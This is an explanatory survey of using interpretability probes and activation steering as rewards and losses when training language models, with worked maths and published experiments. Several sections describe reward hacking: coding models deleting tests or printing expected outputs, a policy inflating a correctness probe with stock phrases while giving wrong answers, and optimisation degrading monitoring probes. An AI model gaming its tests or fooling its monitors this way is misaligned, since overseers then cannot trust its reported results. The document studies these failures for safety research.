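# Interpretability signals as training objectives and rewards for language models

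## How a model's internal states can be read, and where they can enter training

Developers shape a language model mainly by giving it good answers to imitate, or by grading its own answers and adjusting its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) so that highly graded answers become more likely. Interpretability, the study of the computation inside neural networks, provides another kind of grade, based on that computation rather than on the answer. A model computes long lists of numbers before producing each word, and researchers can often tell from them whether a sentence contains a false claim, or whether a piece of code cheats the test it has to pass. Since about 2024, some researchers have used such readings in training.

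Critics call training on interpretability signals the "most forbidden technique" because, according to *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a post on the AI safety forum LessWrong, optimisation pressure on a method of reading a model eventually degrades that method. Neel Nanda (2026) replies in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that how much breaks, and under which methods, is an unsettled empirical question.

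### Reading a concept from activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each next token from the ones before it. To make the prediction, the model keeps a vector at each token and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which computes a correction and adds it to the vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, has 36 layers and a vector of 4,096 numbers at each token. The activation h at a given layer and token is the value of the vector at that point.

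A probe is a small classifier that takes an activation and returns a number for one concept. The commonest kind is linear:

score = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here w holds one weight for each entry of h, b is an offset, and the sigmoid σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. To train the probe, a researcher collects texts with and without the concept, runs them through the language model, saves the activations, and adjusts only w and b, keeping the language model frozen. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which for a score p is −ln p on a text that has the concept and −ln(1 − p) on a text that lacks it. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a probe that later served as a reward, using 500 responses with 3,766 labels that cost only about $2.43 in total.

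Suppose activations had only two entries, the first tracking whether a claim is false and the second whether the sentence is formal. Two false claims sit at (2, 1) and (2, −1), and two true ones at (0, 1) and (0, −1). The probe, which should score false claims high, starts at w = (0, 0) and b = 0, so it scores every text 0.5. For each text, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to w is (p − y)h, where p is the probe's score and y is 1 for false claims and 0 for true ones. These gradients sum to (−2, 0). Gradient descent moves w in the opposite direction, so the first weight grows and the weight on formality stays at zero. If training stops at w = (2, 0) and b = −2, both false claims score σ(2) ≈ 0.88 and both true ones σ(−2) ≈ 0.12.

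A quicker way to find a direction, which needs no fitting, is to subtract the mean activation of the true claims from that of the false claims: (2, 0) − (0, 0) = (2, 0). *Value Probes* (2026), a study of automated attacks on language models, writes this difference of means as w ∝ μ₊ − μ₋. It agrees with the trained probe in the toy case, but the two can differ. Suppose each text adds its own irrelevant amount n to both entries, so that false claims lie at (2 + n, n) and true ones at (n, n). The difference of means is still (2, 0) if n has the same average in both groups, but along that direction a true claim with n = 3 looks more false than a false claim with n = 0. A trained probe can learn w = (1, −1), which cancels n and gives 2 for every false claim and 0 for every true one.

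The best direction for detecting a concept may differ from the direction along which activations move when the concept changes. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* and prefer the difference of means when the aim is to control what a model depends on. Either way, the result is a concept direction, which is a direction in activation space along which the concept varies.

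Sparse autoencoders are small networks that find directions without labelled examples. They approximate an activation as a sum of directions from a large dictionary, h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, with nearly all the coefficients aᵢ at zero. Researchers look at which texts activate a direction and name it accordingly; a named direction is called a feature. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, gives the example of a text in which a model does basic maths while talking like a pirate. Breaking the resulting weight update down by feature shows that training on the text would strengthen maths, pirate speech and "encouraging and positive language", which has little to do with the other two.

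These tools are nearly interchangeable for training. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) treat the activation of a feature, the projection of h onto a concept direction and the raw output of a linear probe all as estimates of the log-odds that a text expresses the concept.

The quality of a probe's score depends on how the tokens are combined and which examples the probe was trained on. A response contains hundreds of tokens, each with its own activation. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of cheating by coding models, averages the eight highest token scores in a response of up to 600 tokens. Averaging all the scores would dilute the signal from a single bad line. A probe also picks up anything that separates its two sets of training texts, including accidental differences in how the sets were made. *Value Probes* tested probes on examples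 built by a different method from the training examples. The usual measure of a detector is AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best single method gave an AUC of 0.61, and mixing several methods raised it to 0.72. Both are well below the near-perfect figures probes often reach on data similar to their training data, and the gap matters more once an optimiser starts searching for texts the probe misjudges.

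### How training changes the weights

In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply prompts with finished answers, and an optimiser raises the model's probability of each token in those answers. The loss is −log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the model's probability of answer y to prompt x. The model learns whatever the answers contain, so training it on maths solutions written in pirate speech also teaches it pirate speech.

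Preference training starts from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen (y⁺) and one rejected (y⁻). Its most popular version is Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, gives the loss as

−log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

where π₀ is a frozen copy of the starting model and β sets how the loss trades fitting the preferences against staying near that copy. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, then with β = 0.1 the loss falls to about 0.63. Only the gap counts. In practice, Lambert notes, the probabilities of both answers tend to fall, the rejected one further.

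Reinforcement learning uses no finished answers. The model in training, now called the policy, writes its own responses, or rollouts, and a reward function grades them. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several rollouts for the same prompt and compares them. The advantage of rollout i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

and the optimiser raises the probability of rollouts with positive advantage and lowers that of rollouts with negative advantage, with a cap on how far one update can go. If every rollout in the group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the prompt teaches nothing.

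Most versions of this set-up also include a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's output probabilities away from those of the starting model. Its effect has an exact form. The policy that maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence is

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

so a response with one more point of reward gains on its rivals by a factor of e^(1/β). That is about 7 when β = 0.5 and about 22,000 when β = 0.1. A response the starting model would almost never write therefore needs either a large reward or a small β to become common. Many recent recipes for reasoning models drop the penalty altogether, according to Lambert, to let the policy explore further.

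All of this pushes the model towards whatever the reward function measures, which may differ from what its designers wanted. Reward hacking means getting high reward by exploiting that difference instead of doing the intended task. For example, a coding model might get a reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. It samples four rollouts. One repairs the bug, one deletes the test that exposes the bug, and two fail. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The optimiser therefore reinforces deleting the test as strongly as repairing the bug. Jiang and colleagues studied this behaviour and a similar one, in which the program prints the answers that the visible tests expect.

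### Where a reading can enter

A signal that distinguishes the repair from the deletion would let training treat them differently, and it could enter training at several points. Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, lists four practices: adding a function of the activations to the loss and differentiating through it; adding a probe's score to the reward without passing gradients through the probe; altering activations during training, by adding a steering vector or removing a concept direction; and doing any of these while regularly retraining the probe. Bhalla and colleagues also include the choice of training data.

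To use a probe in the reward, a developer replaces the reward r with r − λs, where s is the probe score and λ sets its weight. The score is detached, meaning that no gradient flows through it, so the update can only make some responses more likely and others less likely. Activations still change, because the same weights produce both the text and the activations.

In the loss, by contrast, the optimiser differentiates through the score itself, back through the layers that computed h and into the weights. Such a score is attached. Fel and colleagues write out the gradient for a penalty on the policy's own rollouts, and leaving aside discounting it has two parts:

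E[ s · ∇ log π(rollout) ] + E[ ∇s ]

The left part changes which rollouts the policy samples, while the right part changes a rollout's score without changing its text. Detaching the score removes the right part. In the toy example, a false claim has activation (2, 1), and the probe with w = (2, 0) gives it a score of 0.88. If the score is not detached, the penalty can move the activation to (0, 1), which lowers the score to 0.12 without making the sentence any less false.

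*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) tested probe-based rewards and loss penalties against reward hacking, over three random seeds. The probe-based rewards kept hacking near zero in every seed, while most of the loss penalties suppressed it early but failed later.

A detached score can still drift, depending on which model's activations the probe reads (the reader model). If the reader is the current policy, every weight update can change the score of the same text. Using a frozen copy of the starting model as the reader prevents this, but requires running a second model over each rollout.

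Researchers can use internal readings to label or filter data before optimisation starts. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) use a probe to select the chosen response in each DPO pair, then train on the text alone.

Changing the activations needs no score. Adding a steering vector v turns h into h + αv at a chosen layer, with α setting the strength. Concept ablation turns h into h − (h·v)v for a direction v of length 1. For example, if v = (1, 0), the activation (2, 1) becomes (0, 1). *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes a published method of each kind. Preventative steering (Chen and colleagues, 2025) pushes the model towards an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removes the vector at deployment. Because the vector already supplies the trait, fine-tuning puts less pressure on the weights to produce it. Concept ablation fine-tuning (Casademunt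 and colleagues, 2025) projects the unwanted concept out of the activations in the forward pass and out of the gradients in the backward pass.

Retraining, the last item on Nanda's list, can be combined with any method that uses a probe. It is useful because a probe trained on earlier activations may not fit the model's current ones. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (Libon et al., 2026) compares a frozen probe, a probe trained for some further steps after each model update, and a probe retrained from scratch after each update. All three variants put the probe's score in the loss.

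| Form | Do gradients pass through the reading? | What the optimiser can change | Published example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe score in the reward | No | How often the policy writes each kind of response; activations shift only as a side effect | Jiang and colleagues, against cheating code |
| Probe score in the loss | Yes | The text, and also the activations behind an unchanged text | Libon and colleagues, with a frozen probe |
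| Probe as labeller of data | No | The probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses | Wehner and Fritz, against toxicity |
| Steering vector during training | No score; gradients pass through the shifted activations | Any weights, while the vector already supplies the trait | Chen and colleagues, preventative steering |
| Concept ablation during training | No score; the projection blocks gradients along the removed direction | Whatever lies outside the removed direction | Casademunt and colleagues, concept ablation fine-tuning |
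| Any probe method with retraining | As in the method it modifies | The same things, against a probe that follows the activations as they move | Libon and colleagues, with an updated probe |

Most of these methods target the presence of a concept in the text or the activations, but a loss can also target a model's reliance on a concept. Fel and colleagues give the example of a model that screens job applications. The model is allowed to represent an applicant's gender, as long as changing the gender would not change the score it gives.

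### Why train on internals at all

Rewards read from a model's internal states are appealing partly because they can cost less. Checking whether a program passes its tests takes a moment, but checking a claim in a biography may take a web search and some judgment. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* describes a training run to reduce false claims in which probes on a frozen copy of the model supplied the reward. About 360 training steps cost roughly $2,500, which would have paid for only three to five steps if a large language model had searched the web to check each claim. The same kind of judge labelled the probes' training examples, but the developers paid for that fact-checking once and used the resulting probes for every later rollout.

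The other motive is to train on properties that may leave no trace in the text, however much is spent on checking it. Fel and colleagues point out that a policy that solves a benchmark and a policy that passes it by reading the unit tests can earn the same reward. Nanda would like training to address questions such as whether a model did something for the right reasons, or behaved well only because it knew someone was watching. The case for this use rests more on hope than on results, because it requires a probe that correctly identifies a model's reasons, and Nanda, who favours the research, does not yet trust any existing lie detector.

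Reading a model's internal states may add little when the property is plain in the text. Wehner and Fritz chose toxicity as a proof of concept, and did not expect their probe-labelled pairs to beat pairs from an ordinary toxicity classifier, since toxicity is easy to detect in what a model writes.

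## Using a probe score as a reward

A reinforcement learning algorithm needs one number for each rollout. That number can come from a unit test, a human grader or a probe, so a developer can include a probe score in the reward without changing the optimiser.

### What the optimiser does with the score

Let π(y|x) be the probability that the policy writes rollout y for prompt x, and let R(y) be that rollout's reward. The expected reward is a sum over every text the policy could write:

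J = Σ π(y|x) · R(y)

If R(y) counts as a fixed number, the weights affect J only through π, and the gradient is Σ R(y) · ∇π(y|x). Nobody can sum over every possible text. But ∇π = π · ∇ log π, which turns the sum into an average over rollouts that the policy writes itself:

∇J = E[ R(y) · ∇ log π(y|x) ]

The trainer samples some rollouts, works out for each one which change in the weights would make it more likely, and adds up these changes in proportion to the rewards. With a probe penalty the reward is r − λs, so

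∇J = E[ (r − λs) · ∇ log π(y|x) ]

The score s appears only as a number multiplying the gradient of the log-probability. No term contains the derivative of s, so no part of the update aims to give the same text different activations. (An attached score adds a term that does.)

For example, suppose a policy can write only two sentences, a false one with probability σ(θ) and a true one otherwise. The probe scores the false sentence 0.9 and the true one 0.1, and the reward is the negative of the probe score. At θ = 0, each sentence has probability 0.5, and the gradients of their log-probabilities with respect to θ are +0.5 and −0.5. The policy gradient is 0.5 · (−0.9) · 0.5 + 0.5 · (−0.1) · (−0.5) = −0.2. The update therefore lowers θ, which makes the false sentence less likely and reduces the average probe score, even though each sentence's score stays the same.

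When the score is detached, activations still shift as the weights change, but the update contains no term that favours shifts that fool the probe. The policy can also change the score more directly by writing different words, including words unrelated to the concept, because the activation at a token depends on all the tokens before it. If wrong answers score better after a confident-sounding preamble, the reward reinforces the preamble, and detaching the score does not prevent this.

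### One group of four rollouts

Suppose a prompt asks for a short biography. The task reward r is 1 if the answer covers everything the user asked for and 0 otherwise. The probe's score s is 0.9 if it detects a false claim and 0.1 otherwise. The policy generates two rollouts, one with s = 0.9 and one with s = 0.1.

| Rollout | r | s | Advantage from r alone | From r − s | From r − 2s | From r × (1 − s) |
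|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and accurate | 1 | 0.1 | +1.00 | +1.41 | +1.38 | +1.72 |
| Complete, with a false claim | 1 | 0.9 | +1.00 | +0.16 | −0.32 | −0.40 |
| Incomplete but accurate | 0 | 0.1 | −1.00 | −0.16 | +0.32 | −0.66 |
| Incomplete, with a false claim | 0 | 0.9 | −1.00 | −1.41 | −1.38 | −0.66 |

With λ = 1, the rewards are 0.9, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.9. Their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 0.64, so GRPO's formula gives the advantages in the fifth column. The complete answer with the false claim has a reward slightly above the mean, so training still makes it more likely, but much less strongly than before. At λ = 1.25, it gets the same reward as the incomplete but accurate answer. Above that value, training makes it less likely, and the policy gets more reward by leaving things out.

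Multiplying the task score by the probe score gives an incomplete answer zero reward, whatever its probe score, so a good probe score cannot make up for failing the task. However, the reward no longer distinguishes between incomplete answers.

When the task rewards tie, GRPO's division by the standard deviation can turn small differences in probe score, which may be pure noise, into full-sized advantages. Suppose all four answers are complete and the probe scores them 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.13. The advantages are then +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 for any positive λ, however small, because λ scales both the differences and the standard deviation and cancels out.

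### Which model to read, and how to turn activations into a number

Running the probe on the policy's own activations takes the least compute, since the policy already computes them as it writes. Running it on a frozen copy of the starting model takes more compute but keeps the score of each text fixed during training.

A probe that reads a frozen copy of the policy scores only the text, so its score cannot reflect anything the policy has learned since training began, or a motive that appears only in the policy's own activations. It is effectively a text classifier built from a language model's internals. This works for detecting false claims, because whether a claim is false does not depend on who wrote it, but it is poorly suited to rewarding a model for its reasons.

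The reader can be a model unrelated to the policy. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Language Reward Models* (Macijauskas, 2023), a Cambridge master's thesis that reports one of the earliest experiments, used the question-answering model UnifiedQA-v2 as the reader. The method wraps the policy's text in a question about whether it is truthful, makes one copy ending in "yes" and another ending in "no", and passes both through the reader. A probe then turns the two sets of activations into a reward. In the thesis, "truthfulness" means only answering yes-or-no questions from existing datasets correctly. Training failed with GPT-2 XL, a small model from 2019, but worked with Vicuna, a stronger open chatbot, which improved on the target questions without getting worse at general language tasks.

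Probe rewards were appealing at first largely because some probes can find a truth direction without labels, which would remove the need for human graders. These unsupervised probes turned out to be weak. With the question wording that Macijauskas chose, the unsupervised probe had an AUC of 0.66, compared with 0.84 for an ordinary probe trained on labels. The thesis then used labelled probes in the reinforcement learning that worked.

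Reward models trained on human preferences often encourage sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) fitted a linear probe for sycophancy to the reward model's own activations and subtracted the probe score from its reward. Optimising for the corrected reward made several open models less sycophantic.

A developer who uses a probe as a reward has to choose which tokens to apply it to. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compared using the last token with averaging all tokens, for a probe that judges whether a response meets a stated criterion. A linear probe scored 0.834 on the last token and 0.761 on the average, measured by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and averages the result over the "yes" and "no" verdicts, with 1 as perfect. More complex probes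 added little, with the best small neural network scoring 0.840. The prompt in that study ends by asking for a verdict, which probably explains why the last token is so informative. Goodfire uses attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token, when the relevant words could be anywhere in a span.

Thresholding the probe score discards small differences, including noise, but leaves rollouts tied when they all fall on the same side of the threshold. A raw score preserves their ranking, but also rewards the model for pushing an already good score from 0.97 to 0.99 by whatever means. Goodfire clips its scores to between 0.1 and 0.95, so going beyond either limit doesn't change the reward. It also subtracts each group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, so a group with nearly equal scores produces small advantages instead of inflated ones.

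### Goodfire's training run against false claims

Goodfire calls its method Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards (RLFR). It used the method to train Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters, on prompts from a set of about 20,000 that ask for long, fact-filled answers on subjects such as biography, medicine and law. The training rewarded Gemma for dealing with its own mistakes after a probe had flagged them, rather than directly for its answers.

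Goodfire trained four probes on the activations of the starting model. The localisation probe marks which tokens make up a single checkable claim. The classification probe estimates the chance that the claim is false, and a claim scoring 0.7 or more is flagged. The policy then receives the flagged claim in a separate context and must maintain, retract or correct it in a sentence or two. The correction probe grades each correction by estimating the probability that it succeeded, and the retraction probe does the same for retractions.

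The labels came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model with web search. It checked about 5 million claims in Gemma's answers and found 23% of them unsupported. It then graded about 660,000 attempts by the untrained Gemma to repair unsupported claims, and judged 15% of the corrections and 69% of the retractions successful. On held-out examples, the classification probe had an AUC of 0.94, and the two reward probes each had an AUC of 0.88.

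The reward is roughly the product of three factors: whether the attempt is legible, whether it is substantive and on topic, and its probe score. The starting model judges the first two by reading the text. In practice, an attempt gets −0.2 if it is illegible, badly formatted or too long, and 0 if it is vague, breaks character or does not do what it announced. Any other attempt gets its probe score, read from the frozen copy. The probes therefore don't have to detect gibberish, and the policy gains nothing by producing gibberish that scores highly on them.

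Retracting is much easier than correcting, and an unconstrained policy would retract everything. Goodfire therefore subtracts a penalty μ from the retraction score and multiplies the result by 0.65. The penalty rises when retractions exceed 40% of attempts and falls when they drop below that level. With μ = 0.1, a retraction that the probe scores 0.9 receives a reward of (0.9 − 0.1) × 0.65 = 0.52, so a specific correction receives more if its own probe score is above 0.52. After 60 steps, the policy successfully retracted about 50% of the false claims that the probes caught and corrected only 3%. By the end of training at step 360, the figures were 36% and 17%. The total had hardly changed, so the last 300 steps mainly replaced retractions with corrections.

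The headline result is a 58% drop in hallucinations (unsupported claims), but the trained model alone achieves only a small part of it. On the test prompts, the untrained Gemma made about 17.5 unsupported claims out of roughly 64 per answer. The results of the remaining steps, averaged over three training runs, were as follows.

- The trained policy, writing without any help, made 15.8. This is the 10% that comes from the weights alone. Training graded only the repairs, so the improvement in ordinary answers is a spillover.
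- With the probes running during writing, and each correction or retraction placed in the answer as the policy went on, new unsupported claims fell to 9.6 per answer. This accounts for 35 points. A visible correction seems to make the model more careful afterwards, and it stops later sentences from building on the mistake.
- The repairs themselves account for the last 13 points. The probes caught about 5.4 of the 9.6, and the policy fixed or withdrew 3.1 of these. Against that, it spoiled about 0.9 true claims per answer that the probes had flagged by mistake. The net gain is 2.2, which leaves 7.4.

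These figures use best-of-32 sampling, in which the policy writes 32 candidate repairs, a majority vote picks the action and the reward probes pick the best candidate. With a single sample, the total fall is still about 57%. The original Gemma, without reinforcement learning but with the same probes and the same corrections in context, already reaches about 31%. So roughly half of the 58% needs no reinforcement learning, and most of the rest appears only when the probes run alongside the model.

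To test whether Gemma could grade itself instead of relying on probes, Goodfire had the untrained model write 256 repairs for each flagged claim and compared two ways of choosing among them. Of the repairs chosen by probe score, 34% succeeded, compared with 22% of those chosen using Gemma's own verbal grades from 1 to 10. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's verbal grades made the policy hallucinate more. At least for this model, the activations contained information about factual errors that its verbal grades did not capture.

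The cost comparison is the strongest argument for the method. Computing the rewards with the probes for the first 300 steps took 12.4 hours on 128 GPUs, which Goodfire prices at $3,818. Getting the same rewards from Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064, about ninety times as much. (The lower figure given earlier for the entire run comes from Goodfire's blog post and is hard to reconcile with this one, which covers only the rewards.) The comparison leaves out the cost of labeling the probes' training data. At the same price per request, grading the 660,000 repairs used to train the two reward probes would cost about $23,000, which reduces the saving on a single run to roughly thirteenfold. The saving grows with each additional run that reuses the probes.

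Training barely changed the model's general ability. Across ten standard benchmarks, most scores moved by less than a point, and the largest drop was from 69.2 to 67.2 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. The trained model made as many claims per answer as before, so it did not reduce its errors by saying less. In a blind comparison of about 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time.

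Training had side effects on how the model repaired flagged claims. When the probes wrongly flagged a true claim, the untrained Gemma maintained it in roughly 30 to 45% of cases, while the trained policy did so in less than 0.5% of cases in every run. The reward gave credit for good corrections and good retractions but never for maintaining a claim, so the policy learned to correct or retract whatever was flagged. In about 3% of answers, a mistaken retraction near the start derailed the rest of the answer. In one of these, the policy denied knowing of a real Supreme Court case that the user had asked about, then kept interrupting its own discussion of the case.

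The probes still worked after training, which matters for using them alongside the model and for the wider dispute about training on internals. On the trained policy's activations, the two monitoring probes had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.56 with corrections in context, and 0.88 and 0.61 without. Precision is the share of flagged claims that were unsupported, and recall is the share of unsupported claims that were flagged. Recall was 0.62 on the untrained model, so it hardly changed. The repairs selected using the reward probes were also equally good whether the probes ran on the trained policy's activations or the frozen copy's.

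Goodfire concludes that the policy could change its behaviour far more easily than its representations. The derivation gives reason to expect this. The reader was frozen and the score detached, so nothing in the reward depended on the policy's activations, and only drift that arose as a by-product of training could have spoiled the probes. The run shows that 360 steps of such drift were harmless in this model. It provides weaker evidence about whether the policy learned to write text that fools a grader, because the same Gemini pipeline labelled the probes' training data and graded the final results. Goodfire checked more than 500 labels by hand, but a policy that had learned to exploit Gemini's blind spots would still look successful.

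### Probes as cheap judges

Rubric-based reinforcement learning grades an answer against a list of criteria written for that question, such as "states that fusion converts mass into energy". Usually a large language model reads the answer once for each criterion, which is slow. The rubric study replaces it with a frozen 1.7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen3 series and a linear probe. For criteria with weights wⱼ and probe scores pⱼ, the reward is

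R = Σ wⱼ pⱼ / Σ wⱼ

The probe learned to reproduce verdicts by OpenAI's GPT-4o. When the small Qwen model answered in words whether a response met a criterion, its macro-F1 was 0.44, mostly because it accepted criteria that the response only touched on. A probe on the same model's activations reached 0.835, so, as with Gemma, the activations contained information that the model's written answers did not convey.

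The study then trained a separate 4-billion-parameter policy on science questions using GRPO with four responses per prompt, varying only the judge between runs. GPT-4o scored the final policies on 100 reserved questions. The untrained policy scored 0.232. Training with the probe reward raised this to 0.643, and training with an 8-billion-parameter judge that writes out its verdicts raised it to 0.594. The confidence intervals overlap heavily (0.573 to 0.708 against 0.523 to 0.662), so the probe seems to have worked about as well as the larger judge. Judging took 2.3 hours with the probe and 25 with the judge that writes out its verdicts. The full run shortened only from 11.2 hours to 8.9, because generating rollouts and updating the policy take most of the time.

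The probe on the 8-billion-parameter model was the most accurate of all on a fixed set of responses, with a macro-F1 of 0.864, but the policy trained on its scores got 0.506, the worst result of the four probe sizes. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* suggests saturation as the cause. Late in training, this probe gave every response in eight sampled groups a reward above 0.95, and the within-group standard deviation averaged 0.0005. GRPO can still turn gaps that small into full-sized advantages, so the policy was probably learning from noise by then. At least one of the policy's answers repeated stray chat-formatting text, and GPT-4o scored it 0.

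As in Goodfire's work, the reader was frozen. Here it was also a different model from the policy, so drift in the reader cannot have caused this result. The policy came to produce texts on which an accurate probe was wrong, or at least no longer informative. The smaller probe showed milder signs of the same problem. Its average reward in the sampled groups was 0.91, well above the 0.643 that GPT-4o gave the finished policy, though on different questions. In 100 blind comparisons, members of the research team still preferred that policy's answers 72 times and the untrained model's 6 times, so most of the gain was real.

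### A correctness probe as the only reward

The clearest failure comes from a Stanford course project, Yeung and Ramaswamy's *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (2026). They used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model, on Countdown puzzles, where the player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. A simple program can check every answer, so they could always tell when the probe was wrong.

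The model was first trained as usual, with the checking program as the reward. After that, a linear probe on the token that closes the model's reasoning predicted whether the answer that followed would be correct, with an AUC of 0.98. Using the probe to pick one of 16 solutions written by the model raised accuracy from 55% to 67%.

In the next experiment, the probe score was the whole reward. The score and accuracy stayed close together for about 30 steps, then separated. By step 100, the average probe score had risen from 0.45 to 0.99, while accuracy had fallen from 57% to 32%. A second run, which started from a model trained only to imitate worked examples, deteriorated almost immediately. The accuracy of its first answers to new puzzles fell from 29% to 7% by the end.

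In the model's earlier training data, correct solutions tended to contain tidy phrases such as "step by step" and "this works", so the probe had learned to detect the phrases as well as correctness. Yeung and Ramaswamy tracked seven such phrases in the rollouts. After ordinary training, 15% of solutions contained at least three of them, and the correlation between the phrases and correct answers was 0.32. In the second run, 100% of solutions contained at least three, and the correlation was 0.03. One solution to a puzzle with the target 25 laid out its reasoning neatly but gave the answer (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which equals 84.

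Yeung and Ramaswamy describe this as the danger of giving the policy gradient access to the probe. The phrase is misleading, because no gradient passed through the probe. The score was detached and entered as a number, as in the derivation, and the policy gamed the probe by changing the text it generated. They also report that the probe's direction began to influence the model's answers. After training, adding that direction to the activations raised accuracy by 8 points more than adding a random direction did, compared with about 2 points more before training. The 8-point difference is eight puzzles out of 97, and the effect reversed when the direction was added at twice the strength, so it could easily be chance.

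The Countdown run differed from Goodfire's in several ways, and nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it is not certain why only the Countdown run collapsed. In Countdown the probe score was the entire reward, while Goodfire's policy also had to satisfy judges who read the text. Goodfire's reward probes were trained on hundreds of thousands of graded repairs, including many fluent failures, but the Countdown probe had few examples that separated good style from good arithmetic. Goodfire's reader stayed fixed, whereas Yeung and Ramaswamy reloaded theirs from the latest checkpoint in each round, so it changed along with the policy. The invented phrases in the Countdown solutions and the saturated probe in the rubric study suggest that the reader mattered less than what the probe had learned to recognise.

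Yeung and Ramaswamy tried two ways of keeping the probe in training while limiting the damage. The first multiplies the probe score by the checking program's reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for a wrong one in the right format. A wrong answer can then never earn more than 0.1, even if its probe score is high. The second samples eight solutions, uses the probe to select four, and trains on those with the ordinary reward. Neither run collapsed. First-answer accuracy was 61.1% with the first method and 59.8% with the second, compared with 58.3% for ordinary training. With only one solution per puzzle, these differences are too small to count as improvements. Training on the selected solutions did change the policy's style, reducing the number of answers per rollout from 1.8 to 0.9.

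However, selection also depends on the quality of the signal. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, which studies a robot-control model rather than a language model, used sparse-autoencoder features to choose among candidate actions, without any training. The chosen actions scored much higher on the features, but the robot succeeded in only one of four episodes, the same as with random choices. When actions were sampled without the features, it succeeded in three. Four episodes is a very small sample, but the result shows that a signal can describe a policy's states well and still be bad for choosing its actions.

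The safest proposal takes the probe out of the reward altogether and uses it as a baseline, the amount a trainer subtracts from each reward to get the advantage. For rollout i in a group of G,

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (1 / (G − 1)) · Σ vⱼ, summing over the other rollouts j ≠ i

where r is the checking program's reward and v is the probe's prediction. If a correct solution earns 1 and the probe scored the three other attempts 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, its advantage is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The baseline does not depend on what rollout i says, so it multiplies E[∇ log π], which equals Σ ∇π = ∇1 = 0. On average it therefore adds nothing to the gradient, and the policy gains nothing by raising its probe score. A good baseline can make the updates less noisy, but it leaves the target of training unchanged, so the probe can no longer teach the policy anything that the checking program does not already reward. Yeung and Ramaswamy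 wrote the code for this version and did not run the experiment.

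## Penalising reward hacking with a probe

A baseline leaves the target of training unchanged, so it is no help when the policy can cheat the checking program itself. The program goes on rewarding the cheating. To discourage it, a developer can use a probe to pick out the rollouts that cheat and pay less for them, with the reward

R − λψ

where R is 1 if a solution passes the tests and 0 if it fails, ψ is the probe's score for cheating, from 0 to 1, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Experiments with this kind of penalty have had opposite results. In some, almost all the cheating disappeared, and in others most runs learned to cheat anyway.

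### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose the probe scores a cheat 0.9 and honest code 0. An honest pass earns a reward of 1, an honest failure earns 0, and a cheat that passes earns 1 − 0.9λ. The cheat earns 0.1 at λ = 1, more than an honest failure, and −0.8 at λ = 2, which is less. The cheat and the honest failure earn the same reward at λ = 1/0.9, or about 1.11.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of rewards within each group, so even the margin of 0.1 can produce a large advantage. On a hard problem, one of eight rollouts might cheat while the other seven fail honestly. With no penalty, the cheating rollout gets a reward of 1, the others get 0, and the cheating rollout's advantage is +2.65. At λ = 1 its reward falls to 0.1, but its advantage is still +2.65 because the division cancels the penalty. At λ = 2 its advantage is −2.65. In a group like this, the weight λ can change the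 sign of the advantage but not its size.

If one of the seven honest rollouts solves the problem, however, the rewards at λ = 1 are 1, 0.1 and six zeros. The mean rises to 0.14, and the cheat's advantage drops to −0.11. A weak penalty can therefore work on problems the policy sometimes solves but have no effect on those it never solves.

The penalty weight λ also has an upper limit, which depends on how the probe scores honest code. If the probe scores honest passes at 0.2 and failures at 0, then at λ = 10 an honest pass gets a reward of −1, and failing gets a higher reward.

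### Cheating that the prompt permits

Jiang and colleagues tested the penalty on Qwen3-8B, which had up to three turns to solve each programming-contest problem. They used two versions of a prompt that permits shortcuts. In one, the model could edit the tests. In the other, the tests were read-only, but they told the model that a program printing the expected outputs would count as success. The model took a shortcut in about 22% of attempts in the read-only version, compared with 0.9% when they removed the permission from the prompt. The results therefore concern how to restrain a model that already cheats, and are little evidence of how often models cheat unprompted.

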